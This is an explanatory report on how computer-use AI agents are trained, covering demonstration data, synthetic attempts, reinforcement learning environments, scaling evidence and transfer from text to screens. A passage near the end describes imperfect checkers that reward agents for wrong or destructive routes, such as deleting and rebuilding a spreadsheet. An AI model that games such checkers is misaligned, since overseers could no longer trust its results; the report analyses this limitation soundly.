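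Standard Intelligence concludes that computer use is no longer short of data and is now limited by computing power. It repeats the claim in *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announced $75 million in new funding. The claim is plausible for mouse movements, but the evidence is thin for useful office work because the company has published no score on a standard benchmark such as OSWorld. The internet also has plenty of film editing, coding livestreams and video games, but hardly anyone uploads recordings of office work such as payroll.

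### Using stronger models as demonstrators

Developers can also create demonstrations without people. A strong model attempts invented tasks, then the developers discard the failed attempts and train a weaker model on the rest.

ProCUA-SFT collected 93,000 such attempts. It put real spreadsheets and presentations on working desktops, generated tasks about those files and checked that each task was possible before collecting attempts at it. After training on this data, UI-TARS 7B, the model that got so much worse on AgentNet, rose from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld. Smaller collections help too. In *ANCHOR*, 1,000 synthetic demonstrations raised one model's score from a very low 0.47% to 7.01%. *OS-Wizard* uses tutorials to guide the exploration of specialised programs that general models have little knowledge of.

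*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with tutorial videos. The team searched for videos covering more than 650 programs. A stronger model extracted the tasks each video demonstrated, broke them into reusable pieces and combined the pieces into new tasks, each with an automatic checker. When an attempt went wrong, the system estimated where the error began, restored the computer to a snapshot from before that point and let the agent continue with a hint. For tasks made of 40 pieces across three programs, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 49.8%, giving the team many more long demonstrations to train on.

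The team fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on about 115,000 tasks and used another 12,000 for reinforcement learning. The model's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.6 to 80.2. On OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 benchmark of tasks that take people hours, its average score rose from 0.8 to 36.9. The team doesn't say how much the data cost, but the project used 128 high-end chips for training and a system that can run more than 2,000 virtual computers at once. The spending has therefore shifted from paying people to paying for computing.

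The method's main weakness is its dependence on the teacher. Yu and colleagues found that stronger teachers produced larger gains, and that gains were limited when the model prepared its own training data. The method can therefore help a developer catch up, but the developer with the best model has no stronger model to learn from. It has to rely more on practice with automatic rewards, which *Qwen-CUA* (2026) applies to complete attempts at a task.

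Recordings of failed attempts are also scarce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* that public datasets consist mostly of successes and seldom mark where a failed attempt went wrong. They made artificial failures by pairing a recording of one task with a plausible instruction for a different one. A small model trained on 53,000 videos, including these, was 84.7% accurate at judging whether an agent had completed its task, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. That makes it useful for filtering synthetic demonstrations, although it misjudges about one attempt in seven.

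### How much of the objection survives

Patel's claim that no large collection of computer use exists was reasonable in June 2025 but is much weaker now. There is an enormous amount of raw video, and automatic labelling of mouse actions works tolerably well. Patel's comparison with text from 1980 was probably too gloomy even then, because a model that learns to use a computer has already read most of the internet, as Patel partly conceded. Collecting more screen recordings can't show how much that reading transfers to computer use.

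Long tasks remain a problem. The recordings from Nayak and colleagues last 20 seconds on average and the YouTube tutorials average 39 steps, while a company's tax return could take a week. Patel was also right about slow feedback, because the model from Yu and colleagues took an average of 67 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task. Snapshots and parallel computers reduce the waste, but each attempt still takes that long to finish.

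His point about small innovations has mixed support. Three years passed between Video PreTraining in Minecraft and its use on YouTube software tutorials, and details such as added reasoning mattered a great deal. Once researchers had worked out some of these details, progress was quick. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified in 2025 with 72 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues' best model scored 80.2% the next year with 27 billion, though it started from a much better base model.

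Su's strongest argument is about context and know-how, since recordings of people elsewhere, however many there are, won't show how a particular company approves its expenses. New employees don't know this either, but they learn by asking colleagues, making a few mistakes and remembering the answer. Agents may lack a way to learn on the job like this, which Su also thinks they need.

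## How is a model trained by trial and error on a computer, and does more of it help?

A model that learns from demonstrations is limited by whoever made them. *EvoCUA* (January 2026) describes a model that reached this limit. It completed 56.7% of OSWorld tasks after learning mostly from saved synthetic attempts, and its developers concluded that closing the remaining gap would require practice on live computers. Such practice needs computers, tasks and a way to tell whether each attempt worked. *Qwen-CUA*, an August 2026 report from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab, describes in detail how to set this up on a large scale.

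### Building somewhere to practise

Qwen-CUA has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. It operates a computer from screenshots alone, using mouse and keyboard actions. It can also wait for the screen to update, ask the user a question or declare the task finished.

The model practised on Alibaba's cloud, where the team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors (rented shares of physical processors). That is enough to run tens of thousands of desktops at once, although the final reinforcement learning run used at most 2,000 at a time. For each attempt, the system restores a saved starting state, sends screenshots to the model and the model's actions to the desktop, then runs a checking program and resets the machine.

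Real websites are poor places to practise because researchers can't reset them to the same state or inspect their databases. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 94 imitation web apps instead. One agent planned each app from research on the real product, another wrote the code, and a third tried every button and reported faults until the app matched the plan. The researchers control the app's data, so the same imitation mail program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. The Qwen team built on this design, and Qwen-CUA practised on similar imitation services as well as on office, creative, scientific and engineering software.

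Each task also needs a checker, a program that scores the result. For the sales sheet, an agent in the CUA-Gym system would prepare two desktops, one with 1,250 in cell B7 and one with 1,520. A separate agent would write the checker. It would see the instruction and both desktops but not the scripts that produced them, because an agent that had built the answer itself might write a checker that looked for traces of its own method. The two agents revise their work until the checker can tell the desktops apart. Several language model votes then weed out ambiguous tasks, and a strong model attempts each remaining task to confirm it's possible. This process produced 32,112 tasks.

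The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks. Some cover ordinary operations in a particular program. Others leave out a fact that the agent needs, such as which client an invoice is for, and a simulated user supplies it only if the agent asks. The agent gets no reward for asking, because the reward depends on the final state of the computer.

The longest tasks are made up of linked phases. An agent might have to find a complaint in an inbox, correct the customer's order in a spreadsheet and then send a revised invoice. The team checks the state of the computer at the end of one phase, saves it and builds the next phase from it. They can then find a faulty phase without rerunning the whole task, and the model can still practise the task from start to finish.

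Qwen-CUA learned from demonstrations as well as by trial and error. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on recordings of people doing realistic work on personalised desktops and on demonstrations by other models. After each full round of training, they looked for tasks the model still failed and collected new demonstrations of them. They went back to an earlier saved version of the model and fine-tuned it on the improved data, so that side effects of the previous round wouldn't accumulate. Finally, they gave this new model eight tries at each candidate practice task and kept only the tasks it solved at least once but not every time.

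### One reward for a whole attempt

The reason for that last rule lies in how the training scores attempts. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the system compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts at the sales sheet succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

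If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

Qwen-CUA's groups contain 16 attempts. The system starts 20 per group, because some time out or produce malformed actions, and keeps the first 16 valid ones. Each update to the model uses up to 2,048 attempts across 128 tasks, and a full run of 1,000 updates uses about two million attempts.

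Every token the model writes during an attempt gets the same advantage, and a training attempt can last for 100 turns. Training therefore reinforces any useless steps in a successful attempt, such as opening the wrong menu, and discourages any good steps in a failed one, which may include 90 good clicks before the mistake. On OSWorld 2.0's long tasks, the finished model takes 219 turns on average, so a single reward for such a task would have to cover hundreds of actions.

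The team accepts this because the checker tests only the final state of the computer, which doesn't show whether the 37th click was a good one. There is also no single correct sequence to compare the attempt with, since someone can save a file with ctrl+s or through a menu. With enough attempts, much of the misplaced credit averages out. Nearly all the successful attempts at the sales sheet will include a click on B7, while clicks on B8 will appear mostly in failures. But this takes many attempts, and it gets harder as tasks get longer and each action has less influence on the result.

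*PRO-CUA* (2026) avoids some of this waste by having another model grade individual steps, so the agent can learn from the good steps in a failed attempt. On three web benchmarks, this worked better than imitating only successful attempts. But the grading model can misjudge a step, and the agent learns from the wrong grade.

A long attempt also produces too many screenshots to fit in the model's input. Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20. When the 21st arrives, the system "folds" the oldest ten, replacing them with short text placeholders but keeping the accompanying reasoning and actions. Folding ten at a time leaves the earlier part of the input unchanged for the next ten steps, so the system can reuse earlier calculations.

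Training uses the same method to cut a long attempt into slices of at most 144,000 tokens, and every slice gets the reward for the whole attempt. This lets the model learn from step 80 as well as step 8, but the shared reward doesn't show which of them mattered.

Training also limits how much the model can change at a time. If a token's probability has already changed a lot since the model made the attempt, the system shrinks the update for that token. It shrinks updates from below-average attempts slightly faster, because making one token less likely makes many alternatives more likely, which can destabilise training.

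### What Qwen-CUA gained

The Qwen team compared the result with Qwen3.7, a general Qwen model. They also applied the recipe to Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | Qwen-CUA-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary score | 2.5 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 22.5 | 48.4 | 53.3 |

Qwen-CUA also beat Qwen3.7 on six other benchmarks, with a particularly large gain on scientific software, from 35.5 to 64.5. When Yu and colleagues retested Qwen-CUA for their own paper, they got somewhat lower scores of 84.0 on OSWorld-Verified and 43.6 for partial completion on OSWorld 2.0, but both were still far above Qwen3.7's.

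These are big improvements, but the comparison with Qwen3.7 combines the effects of everything the team did. Qwen-CUA had new human recordings, new demonstrations from other models, several rounds of revision and reinforcement learning. Where the team ran Qwen3.7 themselves, they switched off its extended reasoning, but they ran the competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic at high reasoning settings. Switching it off may explain some of the gap.

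The final reinforcement learning stage allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model was tested before and after it. On a set of held-out tasks from several applications, the score rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end of the run. The gain was 3.6 points for about 49,000 chip-hours of practice. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the team picked the version after 800 updates by its score on these same tasks.

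The 3.6 points measure only what the final stage of reinforcement learning added to a Qwen-CUA model that was already good. Earlier trial and error also contributed to that model, because models from previous rounds had been through reinforcement learning and their failures guided the collection of data for the last round. Measuring the total contribution would require a version of Qwen-CUA trained without reinforcement learning in any round, and nobody has published one.

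The comparison with Qwen-CUA-Max mainly shows the effect of model size. The larger model scored 1.4 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and 2.7 points higher on the binary score of OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, so 2.7 points is about three more tasks completed. The 4.9-point rise in partial score is better evidence that size helped, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Smaller models and cleaner comparisons

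*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each training stage separately. Its agents could call purpose-built software functions as well as click, so the results don't measure screenshot-only control. Before this training, a model with 14 billion parameters completed 15.2% of OSWorld tasks. Imitating successful attempts by other models raised this to 31.9%, and a first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0%.

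Progress then stalled. After a few hundred steps, the model was making much the same choices on every attempt, a problem called entropy collapse. Similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves the advantage formula little to compare. Lai and colleagues had saved successful attempts throughout the training run, while the model was still trying different approaches, and they fine-tuned it on a random selection of these. Its score barely changed, at 41.5%, but its choices became varied again, and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8%. A comparison run that continued without the fine-tuning earned lower rewards.

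In July 2026 a team from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI published *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues), a separate project from the 2025 dataset of the same name. The team trained small models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On OSWorld, one rose from 41.8% to 68.7%, another rose from 33.9% to 67.7%, and a third finished at 66.5%. The models started well apart but finished within about two points of each other, so the practice may have mattered more than the starting model.

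Lv and colleagues' system generated more than 24,000 tasks and kept nearly 3,000 for reinforcement learning. When the partly trained model failed a task, the system found the first step that went wrong and split the task into easier ones. It also combined tasks the model could already do into harder ones. Adding these tailored tasks raised the final score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

The researchers also had the model practise more on tasks that it solved about half the time. Each task's weight is exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²)), where *p* is the model's recent success rate. A task with a 50% success rate has a weight of 1, while a task at 25% or 75% has 0.61, and one that the model always or never solves has 0.14. The researchers chose a fifth of each batch without using these weights, so that the model still occasionally tried neglected tasks. Without this sampling method, the final score was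 63.7%.

The 43.9% reported without the task generator is the model's score before training. The comparison shows that training helped a great deal, but it doesn't show that these tasks were better than tasks from another source.

ScaleCUA's models also practised on the same ten categories of software that OSWorld tests. The researchers found almost no copied tasks, but practice in LibreOffice still helps on a LibreOffice test. CUA-Gym partly checks whether gains carry over to unfamiliar software, because it also tested its models on WebArena, a web benchmark whose sites weren't among the practice apps. Training raised its two models' scores by 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, but by only 3.7 and 2.0 on WebArena. The earlier experiments with Android demonstrations showed a similar drop on unfamiliar apps.

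Yu and colleagues put their CUA-Master model through three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, by which point the fine-tuning had nearly stopped helping on simpler tasks. They then trained the model with ScaleCUA's reinforcement learning method, which added about 15 points on each of two benchmarks of long and difficult jobs, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam.

Four of these projects report scores from just before and just after reinforcement learning:

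| Project and model size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | OSWorld | 31.9 | 45.8 |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues, 35 billion | OSWorld-Verified | about 53 | 62.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, 27 billion | OSWorld 2.0, average score | about 22 | 36.9 |
| *Qwen-CUA*, 397 billion | The team's held-out tasks | 73.4 | 77.0 |

Trial and error helped in every row, including when it followed training on large numbers of demonstrations. The model with the highest starting score gained the least, but it also had less room to improve. The gains aren't directly comparable because the rows use different tests, and the first row's gain includes the extra fine-tuning that restored variety.

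Reaching these scores may not require a specialised project. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the general model Qwen-3.8-27B scored 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.5 on OSWorld 2.0, about the same as CUA-Master, a model of equal size. The comparison can't show how much of the general model's skill came from its own practice on screens.

### Is there a scaling curve?

Researchers have fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning on text problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes in this form:

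score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. Suppose a model starts at 50%, has a ceiling of 80% and a steepness of 1. It scores 65% at the midpoint, 74% with four times as much compute and about 77% with ten times as much. More compute always helps a little, but it can't raise the score past 80% unless something else about the training changes. For mathematics, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that such curves predict results well up to about double the compute used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning were less steady.

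No one appears to have published a fitted curve like this for reinforcement learning on screens. Wang, Lu and colleagues came closest by training the same 35-billion-parameter model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks with the other settings fixed. The 12,000-task run scored highest on OSWorld-Verified and showed no sign of levelling off, while the other two levelled off after smaller gains. This is good evidence that more tasks help, but three runs are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the team ran its largest experiments only once because of the cost.

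Lv and colleagues also plot OSWorld scores against the number of generated tasks, but only for small models. The Qwen team reports that scores rose over successive versions of Qwen-CUA, but warns against treating this as a scaling result because the demonstrations and practice tasks changed between versions.

The variety of environments may matter as well as the number of attempts. Wang, Lu and colleagues claim that more environments bring gains that more attempts can't replace. They tested this with imitation because repeating the reinforcement learning would have cost too much. With 3,000 demonstrations in each case, going from 10 environments to 80 helped modestly. Doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped a lot more. But they didn't try 6,000 demonstrations in 10 environments, so their claim is unproven.

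Better evidence comes from agents that call software tools instead of using a screen. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from none to nearly 2,000. The gains were smaller beyond 500 environments.

A model's earlier training also affects how much it gains from trial and error. *UI-Oceanus* tested a 32-billion-parameter model on live phone mini-programs. The model scored 32.2% after reinforcement learning, and 38.9% if it had first learned to predict how interfaces respond to actions. The extra pretraining and the reinforcement learning each raised the score.

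Extra reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks eventually stops improving a model. The gains stopped after a few hundred steps for Lai and colleagues and after about 800 updates for Qwen-CUA. Adding new tasks of the right difficulty seems to let a model reach a higher level before its gains stop. That is encouraging for Amodei's forecast, since developers can keep making tasks, but these results don't show how many they would need for human-level reliability.

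### Borrowed from code, or new?

Researchers used the learning rule, which is based on group-relative advantages, to train models on mathematics before anyone applied it at this scale to desktops. *HyMobileAgent* traces the main optimisation methods for interface agents to earlier work on language models. *OS-Helix* (2026) lists the variations that different teams use, such as ComputerRL's return to fine-tuning when the model's attempts lose variety. These variations change how the model updates, but they keep the same cycle of attempting a task, checking the result and reinforcing what worked.

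Building practice environments also has a precedent in code. To train software engineering agents, researchers set up thousands of code repositories in which a model could edit the code and run the tests. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite two such projects in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks, into the tens of thousands. They argue that computer use needed more environments and checkers, not a new algorithm, and their own results support this.

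Training on screens requires a lot of extra engineering. An average attempt in ScaleCUA took nine minutes because the agent had to wait for real programs to respond, so the team ran up to 600 desktops in parallel to keep its 64 chips busy. Each training step took 750 seconds when the team split every attempt into single steps, a common way of handling the images, and 265 seconds when it kept a short window of recent screenshots instead.

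The number of screenshots in a model's window can also decide whether a task succeeds. Lv and colleagues asked one model to save several open blog articles as PDFs and name each file after its article. With five screenshots in view, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. It failed every time with only one, because it lost track of the naming instruction, and every time with eight or more, often repeating actions it had already taken. Across all of OSWorld, scores for different window sizes differed by only two or three points. Qwen-CUA works well with 20 screenshots, so five is not a general rule.

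During training in CUA-Gym, the agent began to send several actions in one turn, such as clicking File, Export and PDF, which made its attempts 33 to 45% shorter. It still waited for a new screenshot when the outcome was uncertain, for example when a dialog box might appear. Nobody had rewarded this behaviour directly. CUA-Gym attributes it to the reward formula, which favoured shorter attempts because those that ran out of turns earned less. Reinforcement learning similarly taught text models to check their own reasoning without anyone asking for it.

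Training environments have become cheap to make. Wang, Lu and colleagues say that an expert takes hours to write one task by hand, with its starting state and checker. ScaleCUA's generator spent about $1 on each task it accepted. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports spending $302 on 1,118 imitation apps, or 27 cents each, although about one in six didn't pass its own checks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broader study that includes software engineering, reports costs of $4.10 for a new environment and 18 cents for a new task.

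At ScaleCUA's price, generating 40,000 tasks like Qwen-CUA's would cost about $40,000. Qwen-CUA's final reinforcement learning run used 512 high-end chips for five days, which would cost about $184,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, not counting the desktops or any earlier rounds. Training on the tasks therefore probably costs several times as much as generating them. But *OpenForgeRL* (2026) used only 900 tasks for reinforcement learning and improved on its fine-tuned model on three benchmarks, although it reached 37.7% on OSWorld-Verified.

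At these low prices, the software is simplified and the checkers are imperfect. CUA-Gym's imitation apps leave out login procedures, network delays and rare server failures, all of which an agent will encounter at work. Its checkers test only the final state, so an agent that deletes a spreadsheet and rebuilds it can earn the same reward as one that edits a single cell. When experts reviewed 100 of ScaleCUA's OSWorld attempts, they disagreed with the automatic checkers on 22. The checkers had passed nine failures and rejected 13 successes. Training evidently worked despite this much error, but each wrongly passed attempt still rewarded the model for a mistake.

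*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that real desktops usually have no checker. The makers of an imitation shop know what its database should contain after an order. In a company's own accounting system, someone would have to specify the correct result for every task or rely on a model like Song and colleagues' judge, which was wrong about one attempt in seven. Where neither option is good enough, developers have to train on copies of the software and hope that the skill carries over to the real system.

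## How much skill carries over from text and code to the screen?

Practice on copies of software is only worth the money if the skill carries over to the real programs. Amodei's forecast also assumes, more broadly, that a model which already writes code and understands images has most of what it needs to operate a computer. How much carries over depends on the skill. To correct cell B7 in the sales sheet, an agent has to know that ctrl+s saves the file and that a prompt about its format may follow. It also has to read the 1,250 in B7 on the screen and click B7 rather than a point twenty pixels lower. The internet is full of written advice about saving spreadsheets, but hardly any text describes where B7 is on a particular screen.

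### Testing knowledge, reading and action separately

An ordinary benchmark score combines these skills, so to isolate one, researchers have to change it and keep the others the same. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that when agents are given a memory, information that helps with misread screens may not help with bad plans or missed clicks.

Giving an agent a tutorial is a simple way to test whether it fails because it doesn't know the program. *TutorialGUI* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on tasks in six specialised applications, including the mapping program GRASS GIS. The model succeeded 19.9% of the time on its own, 40.9% with text from tutorials, and 48.2% with text and images. The tutorials didn't make it better at reading the screen or clicking, so much of what it had lacked was knowledge of the programs. On Lean 4, which people use to write computer-checked proofs,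 the score only rose from 3.9% to 7.7%, presumably because a tutorial doesn't make a hard proof easy.

*DocOS* (2026) found a starker contrast on single-step tasks, where most agents passed nearly all of them with documentation and often almost none without it. On tasks of more than four steps, nearly every agent failed even with documentation, which suggests that knowing a program isn't enough to carry out a plan in it.

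Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, measured how much misreading the screen lowers a model's success rate. They trained a language model to operate simulated phone apps using only text lists of what was on the screen. On new versions of the tasks it had practised, it succeeded 87.5% of the time with correct lists and 43.0% when a small vision model produced the lists from screenshots. The same model chose the actions both times, so the 44.5-point drop came from errors in the vision model's lists.

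The researchers then trained the vision model on about 2,000 screenshots paired with correct lists. Success rose to 80.9%, with no change to the model that chose the actions. Training the action model instead, on the same number of screenshots, gave only 55.6%.

This suggests that skill learned in text can work on a screen once something reads the screen properly. But Xu and Wang deliberately picked a cheap vision model that left a gap to study. Much of the gain was also close to memorisation, because looking up stored lists for screens identical to those in training recovered 70% of it. On apps left out of its training, the vision model misread less than before, but the agent's success didn't measurably improve.

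*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies precise action by having agents drag a shape into its outline. In the ordinary version, the shape moves exactly as far as the mouse does. In the altered version, it moves by an unknown multiple of that distance, which changes between attempts, so the agent has to nudge the shape, see how far it went and adjust.

After learning from demonstrations, a model with 9 billion parameters completed 96.7% of the ordinary drags but only 41.3% of the altered ones. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the altered drags to 92.0%, but it still reached only 27.3% and 11.3% on two tasks that involved rotating part of a picture. Few office programs alter the mouse's behaviour like this, but the results show that a model can identify exactly where something should go and still be unable to move it there.

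### What training on text adds

In *Breaking the Data Barrier* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran a fairly direct test of transfer from text to screens. They gave a small vision-language model extra training on one kind of data, usually 150,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it on about 56,000 examples of people and agents using websites and phones. The table shows the share of tasks it completed on WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

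| Extra training | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Mathematics, text only | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Reasoning about code | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Understanding interfaces | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| Turning screenshots into web page code | 6.6% | 9.9% |

Training on text-only mathematics helped the model more on websites than training on interface data did. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two versions of the model landed on the wrong page while trying to post a question on Reddit. The version trained on mathematics detected that the submit button was missing and searched for it, while the other kept scrolling up and down.

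These scores are low and come from an old model. The extra training also included screen examples, so the models in the lower rows were trained on more of them than the model in the top row. That can't fully explain the gains, because the model trained to turn screenshots into code also got the additional screen examples and barely improved.

More importantly, the trained model only wrote instructions such as "click the Issues tab", and a separate, existing model built for the purpose found the tab on the screen. So the experiment is good evidence that reasoning learned from text improves planning on a screen, but it didn't test whether that reasoning helps a model find the right place to click.

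In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model practised 1,700 coding tasks and then improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. The paper concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge and had picked up "a way of finishing work". Skill also carried over from office work to code in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), where a model got better at programming after practising 363 office tasks, such as editing documents and arranging calendars.

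The ability to finish a task is just as useful on a desktop as it is in code. But the coding study tested its model on code and command lines, and the office tasks ran through software tools, so neither measured clicking. The Qwen team's large gains from specialised training also show that a model with general skill still has much to learn.

### From a calculator to a whole desktop

The most cited report of skill transfer is Anthropic's account of its first computer-use model. In October 2024 the company wrote that it was surprised by "how rapidly Claude generalized" after practice on "just a few pieces of simple software", including a calculator. Claude could turn a written request into a series of steps, and it sometimes corrected itself and tried again when it got stuck.

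Anthropic had already trained Claude to use tools and understand images when it gave the model some practice on computers. The researchers were surprised by how far this practice carried over from one program to others, which is a narrower finding than people often make it. They also said that training Claude to count pixels accurately was "critical", because without it the model had trouble directing the mouse. So the planning seems to have come mostly from earlier training, while the pointing needed separate training. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a model that had skipped this practice, or with one that had practised on many more programs.

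*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found a similar split in an agent trained on simulated interfaces. On real interfaces, the agent was right 96% of the time when it had to declare a task complete and 92% of the time when it had to type, though it had no specific training in typing. It was right only 64% of the time when it had to click, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of recognising elements on real screens.

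*OS-Helix* later tested an agent on unfamiliar software by removing whole groups of applications from its training data. The agent kept enough of its performance on those applications to suggest that some of its skill came from elsewhere.

### Minutes on the screen, hours in code

The best-known evidence against easy transfer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR collects results on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve:

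chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(*t* / *h*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of 2 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on a one-minute task, 35% on a four-minute task and 14% on a sixteen-minute task. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

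METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated that the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, and about 50 times shorter as of March 2025. For a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes, the 40 to 100 times range implies a computer-use horizon of roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes. Computer-use horizons were about two years behind but growing at a similar rate.

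METR considers its OSWorld figure very uncertain. It had only each model's overall score, not its result on each task, so it couldn't estimate the slope and used the software average of 0.6 instead. It based the human times on the length of recorded demonstrations, then increased them by 38% because people had completed only 72% of the tasks.

Several explanations are on offer. METR suggested poor tools, and cited a finding by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. In January 2026 a follow-up note from METR gave poor perception as an example of a cause. (The note repeats the range of 40 to 100 from the earlier comparison and isn't a new measurement.)

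Bad clicks and poor perception can explain much of the gap on OSWorld, but not the gap on WebArena, where agents' horizons were just as short even though, as METR pointed out, they could read the page's source. Agents in early 2025 probably also lacked practice at the tasks themselves, since developers had put far more effort into code.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success can fall with task length either because agents are more likely to go wrong the longer they work, or because long tasks involve a different mix of work from short ones. A curve of success against length, fitted across many tasks, can't distinguish between these explanations, let alone show whether the model misread the screen or missed the button.

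These measurements are now old. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the best models completed around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, which take people about two minutes. With METR's slope of 0.6, that implies a horizon of about 10 minutes. OSWorld 2.0's own tasks are harder, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the ones that take people less than 45 minutes. If a typical one takes 30 minutes, the horizon is about 7 minutes.

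METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers software work, has no figure for either model. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, METR's January note gives 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. That is roughly 30 to 40 times the 7 or 10 minutes for computer use. This rough calculation suggests that computer use had improved about as fast as software work without catching up. OpenAI's later results for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 are partial scores, which can't be converted into a horizon.

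The causes of failure seem to have changed more than the gap has. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents now handle individual actions well but lose track of instructions and miss messages that arrive during a task. It also found that, for short tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for an agent. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. One of the harder tasks involved closing a pop-up that kept moving. The agent could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked, a problem that writing code doesn't teach anyone to handle.

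### Better aim, from somewhere

The clearest progress is in grounding, which means finding the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this with high-resolution screenshots of professional software. It contains 1,581 instructions across 23 applications and three operating systems, according to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*. The model doesn't have to plan or finish a task, so the score measures little besides how well it reads the screen and locates the target.

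OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% without tools and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 92.7%. If both figures cover the full set, misses fell from about 365 to about 115. This is a large practical change, because an agent that misses one target in four will ruin most long tasks unless it notices its mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%.

It's unclear whether this came from better vision in general or from training on screens in particular. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". It doesn't say how many labelled screenshots it used, or what the model scored before it was trained on them.

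Another OpenAI result hints at a general improvement. On a test of reading printed music for string quartets, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. Sheet music, like professional software, is crowded with small symbols whose meaning depends on their exact position. Practice at clicking buttons seems unlikely to teach a model to read music, but OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on sheet music too.

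Google argues for transfer more openly in *Gemini 3 Pro*. It says the model's understanding of desktop and phone screens draws on its general spatial understanding, including an ability to point at exact pixels that is also used in robotics. That is plausible, but Google doesn't give a comparison to support this either.

The published experiments mostly suggest that skill with screens comes from targeted training. Anthropic had to teach Claude to count pixels, and Xu and Wang needed only about 2,000 labelled screenshots to close most of the reading gap on familiar apps. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them on labelled screens, and comparing their scores on ScreenSpot-Pro. Until a developer publishes that comparison, the jump to 92.7% shows that current methods can fix most bad clicks, but it isn't evidence that the improvement came from skill in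 text and code.

### Does practice on each program show weak generalisation?

Patel argued in December 2025 that the way AI companies train their models shows how badly those models generalise. People don't practise in advance on every program they might need. He wrote that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building environments that teach them to use a browser or Excel. If they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

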